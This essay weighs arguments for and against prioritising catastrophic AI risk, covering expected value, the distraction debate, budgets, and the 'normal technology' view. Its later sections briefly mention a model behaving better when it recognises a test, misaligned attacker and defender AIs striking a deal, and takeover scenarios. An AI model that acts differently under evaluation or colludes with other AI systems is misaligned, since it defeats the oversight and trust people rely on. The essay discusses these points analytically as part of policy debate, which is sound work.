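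Uncertainty about the future also raises the expected number of future lives. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* defends the case for reducing these risks and mentions an estimate of 10⁵² future people. Even someone who doubts that figure, and gives only a 10% chance to the 0.1% row of the table, should expect at least 10¹² future lives, 25 times the number in the last row. But this reasoning can go too far, because a large enough future can dominate the calculation even if it is extremely unlikely.

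### Tiny chances of vast gains

Suppose you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million lives on average, a thousand times as many as the safe choice. But if you take it, you will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. Many people who otherwise accept expected value would refuse the gamble. Greaves and MacAskill discuss this example and regard the problem as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

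Refusing also has an implication that is hard to believe. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a series of gambles that begins with a certain but modest benefit. Each later gamble has a very slightly lower chance of success than the one before and a much larger prize. Anyone who accepts the first gamble but rejects the last must at some point hold that no prize, however large, could make up for a tiny fall in probability.

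Public spending on AI may not involve probabilities this small. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 billion has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. People routinely take precautions against smaller dangers, such as the one-in-a-million chance of dying on a 500-mile drive. The problem affects Jones's argument even less, because Jones treats mitigation as something people buy to lower their own chance of dying, much as they buy safer cars.

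The problem is more serious for individual donors. A gift of $10,000 would have about a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing the catastrophe. Even counting only people alive today, the donor has a minute chance of saving eight billion lives and will almost certainly save none. A donor who wants to be confident of saving at least one life would do better to buy bednets.

But a rule of ignoring such small chances causes problems when many people follow it. If 100,000 donors each kept their $10,000 for this reason, together they would withhold $1 billion and give up a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, a chance that a government would have good reason to take seriously.

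## Whether the effort would do more good elsewhere

AI safety competes for laws, grants and researchers more directly with two other kinds of work than with distant causes such as bednets. The first addresses harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. The second builds general defences that protect society wherever an attack comes from.

### The distraction argument

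According to the distraction argument, concern about a future catastrophe draws attention and money away from harms that are already happening. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). The complaint tends to return when alarm about AI rises. In September 2026, Sinha wrote in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" that month's policy conversations, after the Hugging Face incident and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

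The argument that concern about extinction from AI distracts from present harms combines two claims. The first is that people who hear about extinction worry less about bias or lost jobs. The second is that legislators and funders have limited time and money, so they do less about present harms if they also work on extinction. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a senator could care as much as ever about deepfakes and still give the committee's only free week to superintelligence.

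### An experimental test

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) tested the psychological claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

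Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, or how large its impact would be. Reading headlines about existential risks raised ratings of AI's capability to cause them by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The table compares ratings of immediate harms between participants who read these headlines and the control group.

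| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the increase of 0.18 remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The drop of 0.42, the only result that fits the distraction argument, narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not reappear in the larger June experiment. In June, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, regardless of which headlines they had read.

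This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms. Years of such headlines might have a different effect. The ratings also can't show what happens to budgets, because a participant can rate both dangers highly, while a foundation has to divide its money between them. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and treats the study as refuting the distraction claim altogether. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) more carefully says that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

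Talk of extinction may not be the best way to raise concern about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and report that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern. They work for campaign and policy groups, so they have a practical interest in what persuades people. If they are right, even someone who worries only about extinction has a reason to talk about present harms.

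### Budgets and political agendas

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the institutional claim as a causal chain. Talk of existential risk supposedly increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The argument holds only if these effects also take something away from work on present harms.

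Swoboda and colleagues doubt nearly every step of the argument that concern about catastrophic AI risk distracts from present harms. AI executives already had the money and connections to dominate policy debates, and tobacco and energy companies used the same advantages to play down the dangers of their products. AI companies still respond to present failures when their brands suffer. In February 2024, Google took Gemini's image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. That same year, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk.

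Later events have weakened the political evidence. California passed SB 53 a year after that veto, and the three main AI safety proposals in Congress are about frontier models. Legislators may have given those bills time they would otherwise have spent on privacy or discrimination. But Congress had failed to pass a general privacy law for many years before its members began discussing extinction, so the new concern can't be the main reason for that failure. One of Swoboda's co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so the paper isn't a neutral assessment.

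Grants give a more direct test. In August 2023, three months after the Statement on AI Risk, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. In 2021 it had given the League $570,000 over five years. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work centred on AI's present harms. Funding for this work did not collapse, but ChatGPT had increased interest in everything to do with AI, so funding might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

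Spending on AI's present harms can grow even as its share of the total shrinks. Suppose funders spend $100 million on reducing AI's harms, all of it on present ones, and warnings of catastrophe then lead them to devote half of their budget to future ones. Spending on present harms falls only if the total budget stays below $200 million. Nobody has measured how much the warnings increased the total.

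In 2025 far more researchers still worked on AI's present harms than on its catastrophic risks. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* estimated that papers on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumbered those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. Microsoft alone reported more than 400 people in its responsible AI division, while perhaps 125 people at all companies combined worked on catastrophic misalignment. The figure of 125 is extrapolated from 2022, and the gap has probably narrowed as safety papers have multiplied. Even so, it is hard to argue that fear of extinction had by then left the older field of present harms short of researchers.

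Some measures serve only one of the two causes. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias from training data, which may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. Funding such measures involves a trade-off, so a funder has to compare how much good the next dollar would do in each field.

### Human frailty

A different argument accepts that AI might cause a catastrophe but denies that anyone needs to study takeover scenarios to prevent it. Swoboda and colleagues call it the Argument from Human Frailty. AI is dangerous, on this view, only in combination with familiar human failings: developers who don't check their data, users who trust a system too much, regulators who put their own interests first. In outline, it runs:

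1. AI can pose an existential risk only if human frailty contributes.
2. Reducing the relevant frailties would therefore reduce the risk.
3. Society has good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios of superintelligence or takeover.

The last step is the least convincing, because people may have to study takeover scenarios to find out which weaknesses matter. Ordinary diligence could have caught the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers. But even a diligent developer would not discover that a model behaves better when it recognises a test unless somebody had thought to look for that.

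Step 1 is also doubtful, because researchers who have never met could each publish harmless results that become dangerous when combined. A defender could count their failure to coordinate as a frailty, but if every possible mistake is a frailty, the argument amounts to advice to avoid mistakes, which gives a funder no guidance. Swoboda and colleagues add that people may be unable to overcome their failings well enough, and might get only one attempt with a superintelligent system.

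The argument supports spending more on training, inspection and careful management, which would help with many kinds of AI failure. It doesn't show that this spending can replace research on takeover.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a fuller alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

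"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will change society over decades, because new methods must first be turned into products and organisations must then reorganise their work around them. Electric power did little for factory productivity for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned their factories around production lines. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can cause serious harm. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a health software company, did well in development but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

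When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, the request doesn't show whether they are marketing a product or phishing for passwords, because the rest of the scheme happens elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main protection to be in email filters, browsers, operating systems and staff training rather than in the model. They think the same defences would help against a misaligned AI system.

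"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative danger it discusses. It defines a risk as speculative if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and research might resolve the question. For example, astronomers in early 2025 gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled the matter. Nuclear war is different because more observation would probably not resolve the uncertainty. The paper also argues that a robot that took the order to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" too literally might run red lights or steal, but its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important.

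Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe, so they look for policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever side is right. They want to reduce uncertainty, for instance by funding research on how criminals use AI and by monitoring failures. They also want to build resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They don't oppose regulation in itself, and a legal review in Jotwell points out that their argument doesn't extend to laws against harms that AI is causing now.

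### Resilience against restriction

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is abnormal enough to justify extraordinary regulation. They describe three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It restricts an activity because of harm that people anticipate, before anyone has demonstrated the harm, and perhaps when a less restrictive option exists.
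- It limits the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible, such as a company whose model a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification. Senator Schiff's proposal to require approval before release would have the first two but not the third, because Congress would have to pass it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider export controls on chips modest, and think testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

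Their main objection is to nonproliferation, the attempt to limit powerful AI to a few actors. Openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions delay the spread of powerful AI by only months. For a longer delay, governments would have to license models, restrict open ones and keep tightening the rules as training became cheaper. A society that had relied on these restrictions would be badly prepared if they failed.

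Computer worms once caused billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers brought down major shopping sites. Societies responded with safer software, faster patching and rewards for reporting flaws, rather than restricting access to computers. Automated tools have for years found far more software flaws than any person could. Anyone can download these tools, but they became a core part of defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to help schools, hospitals and power grids use AI to find their own weaknesses.

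To build a biological weapon, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and pay trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures work whether the attacker learned from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague.

The history of cybersecurity is encouraging, but defenders have to fix flaws as well as find them. A hospital that takes three months to install a patch gains little from a tool that finds the flaw in minutes, while an attacker can use the flaw at once. Screening DNA orders has a similar weakness, since an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the transition won't be smooth by default. They also admit that resilience requires new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US federal government is bad at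 this. Restricting a few companies is easier, and they suspect this is much of its appeal.

*The Destabilising Effect of Technology* (Gabe and Shimi, 2026) argues that society can no longer consistently absorb technological shocks, and that destructive uses of a technology are easier to find than constructive ones. If so, resilience will take longer to build than its supporters hope. But restrictions also need competent institutions, especially if they depend on a treaty.

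### The reply from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users of AI, although the boldest ones set the pace of adoption. Hospitals were slow to buy sepsis software, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly on their own initiative. In July 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" on X, and its owners took it down only briefly. The AI Futures Project considers the most important adopters to be the AI companies themselves, which can use each model to build the next without waiting for hospitals or factories to change.

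The two sides also disagree about how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that it would not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project accepts that performance in some fields has a limit, but sees no reason for that limit to be at the human level.

The AI Futures Project's discussion of defence compares ordinary cybersecurity with espionage. A good password and a spam filter will stop most criminals, but an intelligence agency also has to worry about disloyal staff. Likewise, an AI system that defends a power grid is useful only if it is on the defenders' side. If the attackers' and defenders' systems are both misaligned, they might make a deal. The AI Futures Project still values monitoring and other controls for early systems because they gain time.

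The objection that AI risk is too speculative would also rule out work on other uncertain dangers. Forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war as well, and two skilled groups differed tenfold in their estimates of the annual risk of dying in one. In early March 2020, predictions of a global Covid-19 pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions, and people who waited for proof prepared too late. This example is somewhat selective, because many feared disasters never happen, but it shows that uncertainty about whether a danger is real is no reason to act as if it were not.

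### What Narayanan has said since

In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that the normal-technology framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example from AI that improves itself. He said people should take that possibility seriously, but that no milestone inside a company would suddenly put everyone out of work. He was still making this case in October, in *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show.

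As the normal-technology view predicts, AI has so far had little effect on GDP and employment. But the acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic fits the feedback that the AI Futures Project expected. Narayanan's condition may also be hard to apply. Even the AI Futures Project expects a smooth curve that becomes very steep, so a government waiting for a discontinuity might not see one.

### Where the two sides agree and part

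Both sides support transparency requirements, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and international cooperation. The AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies". A funder who can't decide between the two sides could start with these measures, many of which are not yet in place. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2026 that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on such points of agreement.

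The remaining disagreement is over whether people can recover from the worst harms and correct their mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor think they usually can, because failures will show up while the stakes are still small. The AI Futures Project fears that "we get exactly one chance" to handle the largest danger. Resilience works well when a society can still learn from the harm, which might not be possible after a successful takeover.

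Whether resilience or alignment work would save more lives depends heavily on the chance of an AI takeover, as some invented numbers show. Suppose AI-assisted attacks will kill 500,000 people over ten years, and a resilience programme would save 100,000 of them. Spending the same money on alignment would cut the chance of a takeover that kills all eight billion people by one-hundredth. If that chance is now 1%, alignment saves 800,000 lives on average, and if it is 0.01%, only 8,000. The two options save the same number at 0.125%. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to putting any figure on the chance of a takeover, but a government still has to decide how to divide its money. It could reasonably fund both, since the microbiologists and hospital engineers who build resilience are mostly not the people who would do alignment research.

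Open models are harder to compromise on. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour releasing them, because wide access strengthens defenders and prevents a few companies from controlling AI. They concede that releasing models could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and advise governments to be ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A government can lift a restriction, but the damage can outlast it, as it did with the old encryption rules.
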